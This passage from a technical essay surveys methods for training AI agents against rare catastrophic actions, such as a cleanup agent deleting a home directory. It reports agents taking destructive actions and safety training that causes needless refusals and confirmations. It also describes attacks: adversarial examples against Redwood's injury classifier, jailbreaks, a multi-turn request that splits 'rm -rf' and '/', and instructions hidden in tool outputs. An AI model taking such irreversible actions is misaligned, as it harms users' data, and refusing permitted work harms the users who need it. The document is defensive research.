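| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which an output counted as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe improved the tradeoff between average performance and the probability of a bad output for both SmolLM and Llama. With SmolLM, the gain appeared where bad outputs were already rare. The worst 0.01 per cent of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3 per cent of Llama's scored about as low as the outputs that counted as bad. This suggests failure rates of roughly one in 10,000 for SmolLM and three in 1,000 for Llama, both still far above one in a million.

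RePULSe also appeared to resist attacks better in a test that added an optimized ten-token string to harmful requests. But the test used only ten requests, and it counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 outputs was bad.

RePULSe needs samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many policy updates as the standard methods. RePULSe still did better when the policy had nearly stopped improving, but the standard methods did much better when the policy was still improving.

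This is harder to apply to a coding agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal may have little to learn from if the model starts with very few bad outputs. A graded reward helps because it can lead the proposal from slightly bad outputs to worse ones. In their tests, a target that only distinguished bad outputs from the rest worked less well, partly because it gives no signal when no sample is bad.

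### Searching for inputs that cause failures

RePULSe searches for bad outputs to given prompts. *Adversarial training* usually searches for inputs that make the model fail, then trains on those failures.

Redwood Research, a safety organization, made an early attempt to make adversarial training reliable enough for high-stakes use. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continued short stories, and a continuation that injured a character counted as a "catastrophe". The researchers trained a separate classifier, with 304 million parameters, to block such continuations, so the experiment tested a text filter rather than an agent taking actions.

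"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" began with 166,210 labeled examples and attacked an injury classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each. First, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples meant to fool it. GPT-3 then produced 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks. Finally, contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score.

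The final classifier was harder to attack than the original. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But on ordinary stories, each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious examples. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement. The low miss rates came mainly from a strict threshold, which also made the classifiers block about a quarter of harmless examples.

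Four months later, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples, and blatant failures remained. One researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

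The follow-up suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognizing signs of the attack tools. Contractors had mostly submitted examples of borderline injuries and reused a few tactics, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once during the last round. They recommended training on the worst failures and retraining much more often, so that attackers would have to find new tactics. They did not take the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work, since a larger model and better execution might have produced better results.

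In *automated red-teaming*, a language model replaces the contractors and learns to write prompts that make the target model fail. As Zhao and colleagues described the practice in 2025, the target model answers these prompts, a filter selects the bad answers, and training makes those answers less likely.

Searching for inputs that make failures more likely partly avoids the problem with importance weights, because the failures are the agent's own. Suppose an automated attacker finds a project layout in which the agent deletes the home directory once in 1,000 rollouts instead of once in a million. A thousand rollouts with that layout produce one deletion on average, and the example is on-policy for that layout. It needs no importance weight for the agent's choice, and the penalty applies to an output that is 1,000 times more likely. The frequency of such layouts is still off-policy, so their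 share of the training data needs a separate decision. Training an attacker model also requires some examples of failures, and Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train one for their story task.

### When constructed failures help

Written examples of failures have to resemble the ones the agent would eventually commit, though some differences do little harm. When Ren and Sutherland trained models against rejected answers, rephrased versions that the models had never trained on also became less likely. An agent trained against a stray `~/` may therefore also avoid typing `$HOME/` in the same place. But before GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories, it had tried to change the `$HOME` setting. That mistake begins with a different command, and often at a different point in the task, so training on examples of the stray `~/` might not prevent it.

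The context around the mistake needs to be realistic too. If every written catastrophe takes place in an oddly named project, or in the style of another model, the agent can learn to be careful only where it sees those signs, as Redwood's classifier probably did. A developer can check for this by calculating the probability the agent assigns to each token of a written transcript. If only the catastrophic command is unlikely, the example differs from the agent's normal behavior by a single action, but if the whole transcript is unlikely, the penalty mostly teaches the agent about situations it would never create.

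The simplest way to pass this check is to take one of the agent's own successful rollouts and change a single command. The original and edited rollouts then form a preference pair with the same history up to that command, and the original serves as the safe example. A developer still has to choose which command to change, and can include only the kinds of failure that people have imagined or found through a search.

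## Does it help to start the agent in a dangerous situation?

A developer can set up the situation that leads to a mistake and let the agent choose what to do, instead of writing the mistake itself. Suppose 1 in 10,000 machines has its temporary directory set to the home directory, and the agent deletes the home directory on 1 in 10 of those machines. The base rate of this failure is 1 in 100,000. If every rollout starts on such a machine, the rate is 1 in 10.

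With ordinary starts, 200,000 rollouts contain about two deletions. With the chosen start, 1,000 rollouts contain about 100, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10. A group of 16 rollouts from the chosen start has an 81 per cent chance of containing a deletion, and it almost always contains safe rollouts to compare it with.

As before, we assume that each deletion lowers the careless command's score by about 0.1. In 200,000 ordinary rollouts, the agent encounters the faulty machine only about 20 times, and its failure rate there falls from 10 to about 8.6 per cent. Training instead on 1,000 rollouts that start on the faulty machine reduces that failure rate to about 1 per cent, and the base rate to about 1 in a million. The agent makes these deletions itself, so its choices need no importance weight.

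Starting the agent in a dangerous situation raises *h* but not *q*, so it does little to make the stray `~/` more common. That requires changing the agent's output, either by writing part of it or by sampling it more randomly.

### Restart distributions

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) assumed that a training program can draw the agent's next state from a distribution the designer chooses, which they called a *restart distribution*. This requires an environment that can be reset, but not a full model of how it works.

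A restart distribution is meant to keep the policy gradient from neglecting states that the current policy rarely visits. In one example, an agent with two states starts out spending 20 per cent of its time in one of them. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and improvement stalls. With a restart distribution, the agent keeps starting some episodes in the neglected state.

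Their main guarantee limits how far the trained policy π can fall short of the best policy π*:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here ε bounds the average improvement still available from the training starts, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The ratio compares *d**(*s*), how often the best policy visits state *s*, with μ(*s*), how often training starts there. The guarantee holds for any starting situation, including the faulty machine.

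For a single decision on that machine, γ is 0 and *d** is 1. With ordinary starts, μ is 1 in 10,000, so the shortfall there could be 10,000 times ε. If half of all rollouts start on the faulty machine, the shortfall can be at most twice ε.

Kakade and Langford also warned that a model with limited capacity may improve on the chosen starts and get worse at ordinary work. A policy that is best in every state avoids this problem because it does well from any start. They suggested mixing chosen and ordinary starts, but did not prove how well this works.

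### Saved states and simulated tools

The training program has to restore everything a coding agent has changed in order to start it in the middle of a task. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, restores files, running programs and the model's conversation from the same moment. For example, a changed `$HOME` setting is stored in the memory of a running shell. If the program restored only the files and the conversation, the change would be lost, but the agent would continue as if it were still in place.

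*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents with fewer computing resources. Each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, the program saves the changes to the disk and the conversation so far. It forbids background processes, so nothing important remains in memory between turns. Several new attempts can then branch from any saved turn without affecting one another.

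They used this to recover failed coding tasks rather than to teach safety. In training, each group contained two attempts from the beginning and three continuations of each. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 13.9 percentage points higher than one trained with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5 per cent less time. The same method could return the cleanup agent to the turn before a deletion and run 16 continuations from there.

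When an agent operates a browser or other graphical program, the checkpoint must also save that program's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints that include the browser's memory, but warns that a restored copy may behave differently if it depends on outside services. A checkpoint also can't unsend an email or restore another company's live database. Belayer avoids this problem by preventing agents from changing external systems.

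Simulated tools can stand in for such systems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, a testing method in which a language model simulates the real tools. A developer can tell the simulator that a database is live and has no backup. But training then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts what a command does. If it reports that a harmless command destroyed the database, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Developers can also simulate people. OpenAI, for example, used a simulated user who makes edits that conflict with the agent's.

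### Writing the first part for the agent

Sometimes the danger lies in what the agent has already written, such as a plan to empty `$HOME`. *Prefilling* puts this text into the agent's output or history and lets the agent continue. If the first ℓ tokens are prefilled, the update for a rollout is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\sum_{t>\ell}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the task and *y*<sub>t</sub> is token number *t*. The prefilled tokens affect what the agent does next, but they receive no gradient. The responses of tools get none either. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, applies updates only to the text that the model generates.

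Without this masking, an agent that was given a bad plan and recovered from it could be rewarded for the bad plan too. In group-relative training, equally weighted updates to a shared prefix would cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Supervised training has no such cancellation, so the model would learn to imitate the mistake. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) studies a customer-support agent that repeated the same failed lookup in 5 to 7 per cent of cases. The researchers inserted repeated lookups into its training examples and masked them, so that the agent learned only how to respond to them.

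The agent itself should generate the continuation. Suppose it carries out the bad plan one time in ten. Sampling its continuations shows which commands it chooses, and a penalty then applies to a choice it makes with a probability of one in ten. If an engineer also wrote the deletion, the penalty would apply to text the agent might almost never produce, and the problems with off-policy examples would return.

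*ReTerm* (2026) restores states in which an agent working in a terminal has failed and has a stronger model write the recovery. The researchers filtered out recoveries that broke the rules of the task and kept about 10,000 for supervised training. This helps when the agent would never find a recovery on its own, but it trains the agent on another model's decisions.

### Raising the temperature

A developer can also make rare choices more common by sampling at a higher *temperature*. The sampler divides every option's score, or *logit*, by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities. If there are only two options and the bad one scores *g* lower, its probability is

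$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}.$$

With a gap of 11.5, the bad option has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 at temperature 1 and about 3 in 1,000 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature makes the mistake roughly 300 times as common, without anyone having to write it by hand.

Raising the temperature makes every other choice noisier too. Suppose a rollout contains 100 choices, each with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a sensible token at temperature 1. The agent gets through all of them without a slip 90 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but only 4 per cent of the time at temperature 2. Most of the extra failures would be broken commands and wrong file names.

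A large vocabulary makes this worse. If 50,000 useless tokens each have a probability of one in 100 million at some step, their combined probability is negligible at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 the agent picks one of them about 83 per cent of the time. The stray `~/` then has a probability of only about 1 in 1,900.

It is therefore better to restore a state just before the deletion and raise the temperature only for that command. The resulting data is off-policy because the agent normally samples at temperature 1, so training is biased unless it corrects for the difference. A higher temperature also works poorly for eliciting mistakes that require a coherent plan, such as redirecting `$HOME` and later cleaning it up, because the noise disrupts the plan.

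### Recovery from unsafe reasoning

The best-known experiments with dangerous starts concern chat answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted the first 200 words of a poorly aligned model's reasoning into other models' reasoning, which lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 72 to 35 per cent.

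Their training method, RECAP, prefills the model's response with unsafe reasoning for harmful requests and with reasoning that leads to a refusal for harmless ones. The model has to abandon this reasoning to earn a high reward. The training data contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems without prefilling. The main baseline was trained on the same data with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer received the same score.

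The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first four rows give the percentage of safe answers. "Jailbreaks" are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
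| Fortress (jailbreaks) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The improvement on jailbreaks matters most here because those tests involved no prefilling, so training from bad starts changed how the model behaved even when it wrote all the reasoning itself. But even a rate of 99.7 per cent safe answers leaves about one failure in 300, which is still high for catastrophic actions.

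Peng and colleagues also varied the prefilling, which worked best when applied to half of the safety prompts. When all of them had it, the model failed to learn how to begin safe reasoning on its own. Prefixes of 500 words worked better than those of 700, probably because the model came to rely on the longer ones. Prefilling with *safe* reasoning did worse than no prefilling, since the model could earn the reward by simply continuing it.

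Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, also worked with chat answers, but collected the unsafe beginnings from the model under training:

1. The model reasons about a request, and a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe.
2. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning.
3. Later rollouts start from the stored beginnings, and the model earns a reward if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, helpful.
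4. New beginnings replace the oldest ones, so the collection keeps up with the model's current mistakes.

They compared the three methods on jailbreaks, again without prefilling. The numbers are percentages of safe answers:

| Model | Test | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| | Fortress | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | WildJailbreak | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
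| | Fortress | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| | Fortress | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Self-ReSET did best in every row, though it had no consistent advantage on direct harmful requests. It also did best on unsafe reasoning designed to look harmless, but the two models tested gave safe answers only 23.5 and 37 per cent of the time.

Self-ReSET depends on the model reaching dangerous states by itself. If the cleanup agent meets a faulty machine once in 10,000 rollouts, 200,000 rollouts will produce about 20 dangerous states. Replaying each of them 50 times would give the 1,000 rollouts in the earlier example. But a guard would have to recognize the danger before the deletion, when the only sign is an unusual directory setting.

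### Agents that act through tools

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied tool actions when a malicious user spreads a harmful request over several turns. For instance, the user makes three requests that each look harmless alone: first for a function that returns `rm -rf`, then for one that returns `/`, and finally for the agent to join the two and run the result.

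Their method, ReDiR, uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded conversations up to the last request and discarded those in which the harm had already happened. To get a safe response for each remaining conversation, they showed the same model the whole harmful task in one plain request, sampled several responses, and kept one that safely ended the task. They left the model unchanged and trained an add-on that summarizes the conversation before every action and steers the model towards the safe response.

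The training tasks all involved files. On 295 tasks with other tools, such as databases and web shops, ReDiR reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 59 to 6.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 41 to 0 for Ministral-3-8B, and from 63.4 to 6.8 for Gemma-4-E4B. With the strongest competing defense, between 15.9 and 33.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, which by the rule of three puts its false-alarm rate below about 6 per cent.

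The defense was less effective against instructions hidden in tool output. Those attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B 13.1 per cent of the time with the defense and 20.7 per cent without it.

Dai and colleagues also tested whose responses make the best training targets. None of 30 attacks succeeded when the targets came from the same 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.7 per cent when they came from Kimi-K2.5, a different and more capable model. This supports training an agent on responses close to its own, although each result comes from only 30 attacks. ReDiR's task is easier than the cleanup agent's, because ending the conversation is the right response to a malicious user, whereas the cleanup agent has to delete an honest user's temporary files and leave the home directory intact.

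Ordinary reinforcement learning already improves recovery from common errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent before and after reinforcement learning on 191 histories that ended in a failed tool call. The agent corrected 27.2 per cent of the calls in its next action before training and 41.4 per cent after. About half of the histories came from each version, so neither had the advantage of seeing only its own mistakes. The errors, such as an unsupported argument, were of kinds that occur all the time in training.

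Repairing actual damage is a different skill. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) introduces BackBench, 50 tasks on a Linux desktop that begin after an agent has done harm. In one, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. To recover well, it should delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right channel and tell the people affected.

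Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten recovery plans for each task, and a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chose the one to carry out. The agent itself was not trained. Based on human raters' judgments, people would prefer the result to the unaided agent's an estimated 67 per cent of the time. The raters who compared plans often disagreed, but tended to favor quick, targeted repairs over thorough ones.

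BackBench measures which recovery people prefer in cases where the harm has already been detected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible and that recovery cannot replace prevention. But a quick response can keep an accident from becoming a catastrophe, for example if the agent stops a deletion halfway or saves the last backup before the system overwrites it.

### Does the training carry over to ordinary work?

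An agent may learn little about its own behavior from a prefix it would never write. In robotics, *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a recovery policy from randomized starting positions meant to imitate failures. The robot always started face up, but the policy under training could also leave it face down. A coding agent trained to recover from mistyped paths could be equally unprepared for a changed `$HOME`.

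The evidence from chat and mathematics is more encouraging. RECAP's prefixes came from other models, and training on them still made ordinary answers safer. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of correct solutions to hard problems. The models received no gradient on these very unlikely beginnings, yet became better at solving the problems from scratch. When all the beginnings were very long, the improvement took more training.

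They also proved that, under certain assumptions, training this way does not change which policy is best. But the proof requires every prefix to come from a correct solution, so it does not cover dangerous starts, where the prefix is a bad plan.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own mistakes are better starting points, at least for stronger models. They found that RECAP did no better than DAPO on Qwen3-8B, but Peng and colleagues reported that RECAP raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on WildJailbreak from 80.7 to 90.7 per cent. The models and training data differed, so the disagreement is unresolved. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of starting point in reinforcement learning on tool actions.

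Recovery training also doesn't directly teach the agent to avoid dangerous situations, because the masked prefix receives no penalty. It can even encourage the agent to enter them. Suppose redirecting `$HOME` earns the agent 0.01 in task reward and deleting the home directory incurs a penalty of 1. If the agent deletes the directory after one in ten redirects, the average penalty per redirect is 0.1, so ordinary training discourages redirecting. If recovery training reduces deletions to one in 200 redirects, the average penalty falls to 0.005, which is less than the reward, so ordinary training starts to encourage redirecting.

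An agent that redirected `$HOME` in one task in 10,000 might end up doing so in half of them. The base rate would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400, even though the agent had become 20 times safer once it had redirected `$HOME`. A developer can guard against this by starting some rollouts several turns earlier, keeping some ordinary starts, and penalizing the redirection itself. RECAP failed when every safety prompt was prefilled, which is further evidence for using a mixture of starts.

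As with written examples, the agent may learn to be careful only in scenes it recognizes as artificial. An empty home directory or a conversation that does not match the files could reveal that a scene is artificial. States saved from the agent's own work avoid most of these signs. The training set should also include dangerous-looking scenes where deleting is correct, as RECAP did with harmless requests. Otherwise, an agent could score well by refusing to delete anything whenever the temporary directory looks unusual.

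## What changes when dangerous scenarios are oversampled?

A developer who can start rollouts in dangerous situations must decide how many to include. In the earlier example, 1 machine in 10,000 had its temporary directory set to the home directory, and the agent deleted the home directory on one in ten of those machines. Among 100,000 ordinary rollouts, about ten start on a faulty machine and one ends in a deletion. If the developer raises the share of faulty machines to 10 per cent, 10,000 of the 100,000 rollouts start on one and about 1,000 end in a deletion.

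Oversampling makes the mix of training scenarios unlike real work. The developer can correct for this by giving each rollout an importance weight equal to the scenario's natural share divided by its share in training. The weight is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 for a faulty machine and 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11 for an ordinary one. This preserves the original training objective. If the developer leaves out the weights, the objective changes so that each deletion counts about 1,000 times as much.

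The table compares the options over 100,000 rollouts, counting the push from one ordinary deletion as 1:

| Method | Expected deletions | Push from each | Expected total push | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Ordinary sampling, penalty times 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10% faulty machines, weighted | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 3% |
| 10% faulty machines, unweighted | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3% |

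Multiplying the penalty and oversampling without importance weights produce the same average gradient. But multiplying the penalty still leaves only one expected deletion per training run, so 37 per cent of runs would contain no deletions and the penalty would have no effect in them.

Whether to use the weights matters most when the agent cannot tell a dangerous situation from a safe one. In the earlier example, skipping a check gains 0.01 in reward but destroys a home directory, at a penalty of 1, once in 10,000 uses. With the weights, training still favors skipping the check, but with less noise. Without them, skipping the check destroys a directory in one of every ten uses during training, so the expected loss is 0.1 and training favors checking. If the agent could recognize a faulty machine immediately, both methods would train it to run the check on faulty machines and skip it on the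 others.

In group-relative training, all rollouts in a group start from the same scenario, so they have the same weight. If the program multiplies their rewards by that weight, dividing by the group's spread cancels the weight, just as it cancels the size of a large penalty. The program has to multiply the advantages by the weight instead.

### When the weights explode

Weights reduce noise only if the developer oversamples the right scenarios. Suppose a second fault makes a shared company drive appear inside the project folder. Like the first, it affects 1 machine in 10,000 and leads to a deletion one time in ten. The developer doesn't know about it and builds the training machines from templates in which it occurs only once in a million. The weight for this fault is then 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100.

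The correct total is now two deletions per 100,000 ordinary rollouts. In 99 per cent of training runs, the second fault causes no deletion, so the weighted total is about one. In most of the remaining runs, a single deletion with a weight of 100 raises the total to about 101. The typical error is 500 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for ordinary sampling.

A simple safeguard is to draw most of the rollouts from real tasks at their natural frequencies. If 90 per cent come from real tasks, no scenario can have a weight above 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, and the typical error in this example falls to 53 per cent.

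The sampling distribution with the lowest variance is

$$q^*(s) \propto p(s)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2 \mid s\big]},$$

where *p*(*s*) is the natural frequency of scenario *s* and *g* is the update that a rollout from it produces. In other words, each scenario should appear in proportion to its frequency times the typical size of its updates. If faulty machines produce updates of the same size as ordinary ones, their best share is still 1 in 10,000. If their updates are 1,000 times as large, the best share is about 9 per cent.

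This formula minimizes the noise in the whole update. A developer who mainly wants a clear signal about deletions may oversample more. Giving faulty machines 10 per cent of the mix makes the signal from ordinary tasks only about 5 per cent noisier.

### Algorithms that choose the sampling rate

Three algorithms from before the era of language-model agents set the sampling rate automatically. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed network link. Their method estimates how well a fixed policy performs. In each step, the simulator triggers the event with a probability ε̂ instead of its natural probability ε. The weight is ε/ε̂ if the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it does not. The algorithm keeps running estimates of how much rare events (*T*) and everything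 else (*U*) contribute to the policy's value, and sets

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}.$$

The simulator therefore triggers rare events in proportion to their effect on the result. A floor and a ceiling on ε̂ ensure that steps with and without rare events both keep occurring.

In one test, an agent moved at random among ten ordinary states and had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of entering a rare, very valuable state. The standard method was less accurate than the new one, even though it got 2,300 steps for each step the new method got, enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one rare event. The new method did almost as well as an older one that requires knowing and controlling every transition probability.

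The other test was a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link naturally failed about once in four years, but the algorithm settled on a rate of about one failure every 54 days. It quickly reached the value of a network without spare routes, while the standard estimates were noisy and took much longer to get there.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to a policy that is still learning and removed the need to know which events matter. It alternates between improving the policy with importance-weighted rollouts and adjusting the simulator's conditions, such as wind or friction, to reduce the variance of the policy's gradient.

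They tested OFFER on a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In 1 per cent of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. Ordinary policy-gradient training improved only in normal episodes, so its overall performance barely changed. OFFER learned to handle both kinds of episode. It raised the share of rare episodes to about 80 per cent when the policy had separate features for them, and to about 90 per cent when the policy could not tell them from normal ones. The formula above gives 91 per cent if the penalties are the only difference in update size.

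OFFER also trained a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away but sometimes close, where the ordinary method failed. However, OFFER learns its sampling rates from the rollouts it has collected. These soon include an event that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes but may never include one that occurs once in a million.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapted the first method to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and so can find a policy as well as evaluate one. The agent decided where to run a mobile user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server. Servers failed 1 per cent of the time. In a test with nine locations, the learned value of one choice was −15 with a backup on another server, −75 without a backup, and −81 with the backup on the same server, where it would be useless.

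The researchers then tested the trained policies with failures at their natural rate. Their method had lower costs than ordinary Q-learning on average, and much lower costs when a server failed. It spent more on backups in normal times.

The methods need different information about the environment:

| Method | What it learns | What it must know | What the simulator must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | The value of a fixed policy | Which events are rare and how often they occur | Changing how often they occur |
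| Ciosek and Whiteson | A policy and the sampling rates | The natural probabilities of the adjustable conditions | Changing those conditions |
| Siew and colleagues | A policy | Which events are failures and how often they occur | Changing how often they occur |

These methods all change only the agent's surroundings, so, like chosen starts, they do little about a stray `~/`. They also require knowing how often the hazard occurs naturally, and few developers know how many users have a badly configured temporary directory. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer assumes 1 in 10,000, the hazard gets a tenth of the weight it should.

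If the program draws a coding agent's scenario once, at the start of a rollout, that rollout needs only one weight, so weights do not multiply from step to step.

### How much danger do language-model agents train on?

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) oversampled dangerous requests without reweighting them. They generated 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, with balanced numbers of benign, sensitive and malicious cases. They rewarded the agent for carrying out benign requests immediately, refusing malicious ones and asking for confirmation of sensitive ones. When the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user answered yes or no at random, and the agent had to follow the answer.

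The table shows percentage scores for the models trained on both requests and tool outputs. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model makes correct tool calls.

| Test | 7B model before | After | 14B model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests (own test) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Sensitive requests (own test) | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary tasks (own test) | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
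| BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that the agents kept their general abilities. This is true on their own tests, which resemble the training data, but the larger model lost 28 points on the independent benchmark. The benefit can also be narrow. When trained only on requests, the 14-billion-parameter model became more vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool outputs, which succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time, up from 12.4.

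The share of dangerous cases does not by itself explain the lost ability. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign cases, so only 5 per cent were benign. Their reward scored tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness separately. A 14-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell only from 85.3 to 82.5, while its average risk score across four safety tests fell from 54.8 to 24.8 per cent. With a simpler reward modelled on that of Sha and colleagues, the BFCL score fell to 81.2. The two papers use different models and score BFCL differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

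Several studies from 2026 vary the share itself, though not in reinforcement learning on tool actions:

- *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares shares of 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent in supervised training. Larger shares made models safer, and made that safety last better through later training, but the models became gradually less useful. The number of safety examples stayed at 1,000, so the 80 per cent mix had only 250 ordinary examples, which may explain part of the loss.
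- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests different shares of unsafe prompts in a stage before fine-tuning. Only a share of 25 per cent kept successful attacks below 9 per cent, needless refusals below 10 per cent and usefulness above 81 per cent.
- *DataRx* (2026) finds that more safety data generally meant more needless refusals. In some cases attacks also succeeded more often, possibly because the models had overfitted to a few patterns of risk.

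The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training mix for a large production model from the company Reflection. Reflection trained one model for safety and conversation and another for reasoning and agent tasks, then merged their abilities. Safety tasks, including dangerous tool calls, made up 5 per cent of the first model's reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. The merging stage reversed much of both changes.

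### Discarded groups change the mix

The share that a developer chooses is not necessarily the share that affects training. DAPO, for example, discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones until the batch is full. Suppose 10 per cent of tasks are hazardous, a group has 16 rollouts, and nearly every group of ordinary tasks contains both successes and failures. The hazardous share of the final batch then falls as the agent becomes safer:

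| Failure rate on hazardous tasks | Hazardous groups kept | Hazardous share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18% |

Standard GRPO has a similar imbalance, because groups with identical scores have zero advantages. But if the training includes a KL penalty, these groups still help keep the agent's behavior from drifting, and discarding them removes that effect. Filtering also distorts measurements. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the hazardous groups that remain have a failure rate of about 6 per cent, because each contains at least one failure.

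The mix can instead shift toward hazards. If the agent succeeds in 99.9 per cent of ordinary rollouts but still fails in a tenth of hazardous ones, hazards fill about 85 per cent of the batch. If the agent refuses a harmless request in all 16 rollouts, the filter discards that group too, so training does not correct the refusal.

Reflection instead removed safety tasks that the model already handled reliably before reinforcement learning began. This saves computation, but an agent that fails a task 1 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of passing all 16 trials. Screening with 16 trials per task would therefore remove many of the tasks that could reveal rare failures. DAPO at least keeps sampling such tasks, so it can detect if the agent gets worse at them.

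Choosing tasks by difficulty can determine whether training works. In an experiment in *SAVeR²* (2026), safety training converged when the tasks were moderately difficult for the model, but not when they were chosen at random.

### False alarms and repeated templates

Oversampling dangerous scenarios without reweighting them teaches the agent that danger is common. Suppose 1 machine in 10,000 is faulty in real use, but 1 in 10 is faulty in the training mix. An unusual directory setting appears on every faulty machine and on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. A machine with this setting is then faulty about 1 per cent of the time in real use but 92 per cent of the time in training, so the agent learns to treat the setting as strong evidence of danger.

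If the agent asks for confirmation whenever it sees the setting, it asks about 100 needless questions for each faulty machine. It would have deleted the home directory on only one faulty machine in ten, so it asks about 1,000 needless questions for each deletion it prevents. At five seconds each, these take about 83 minutes of users' time, which is worth it to save a home directory unless users get so used to the questions that they approve everything.

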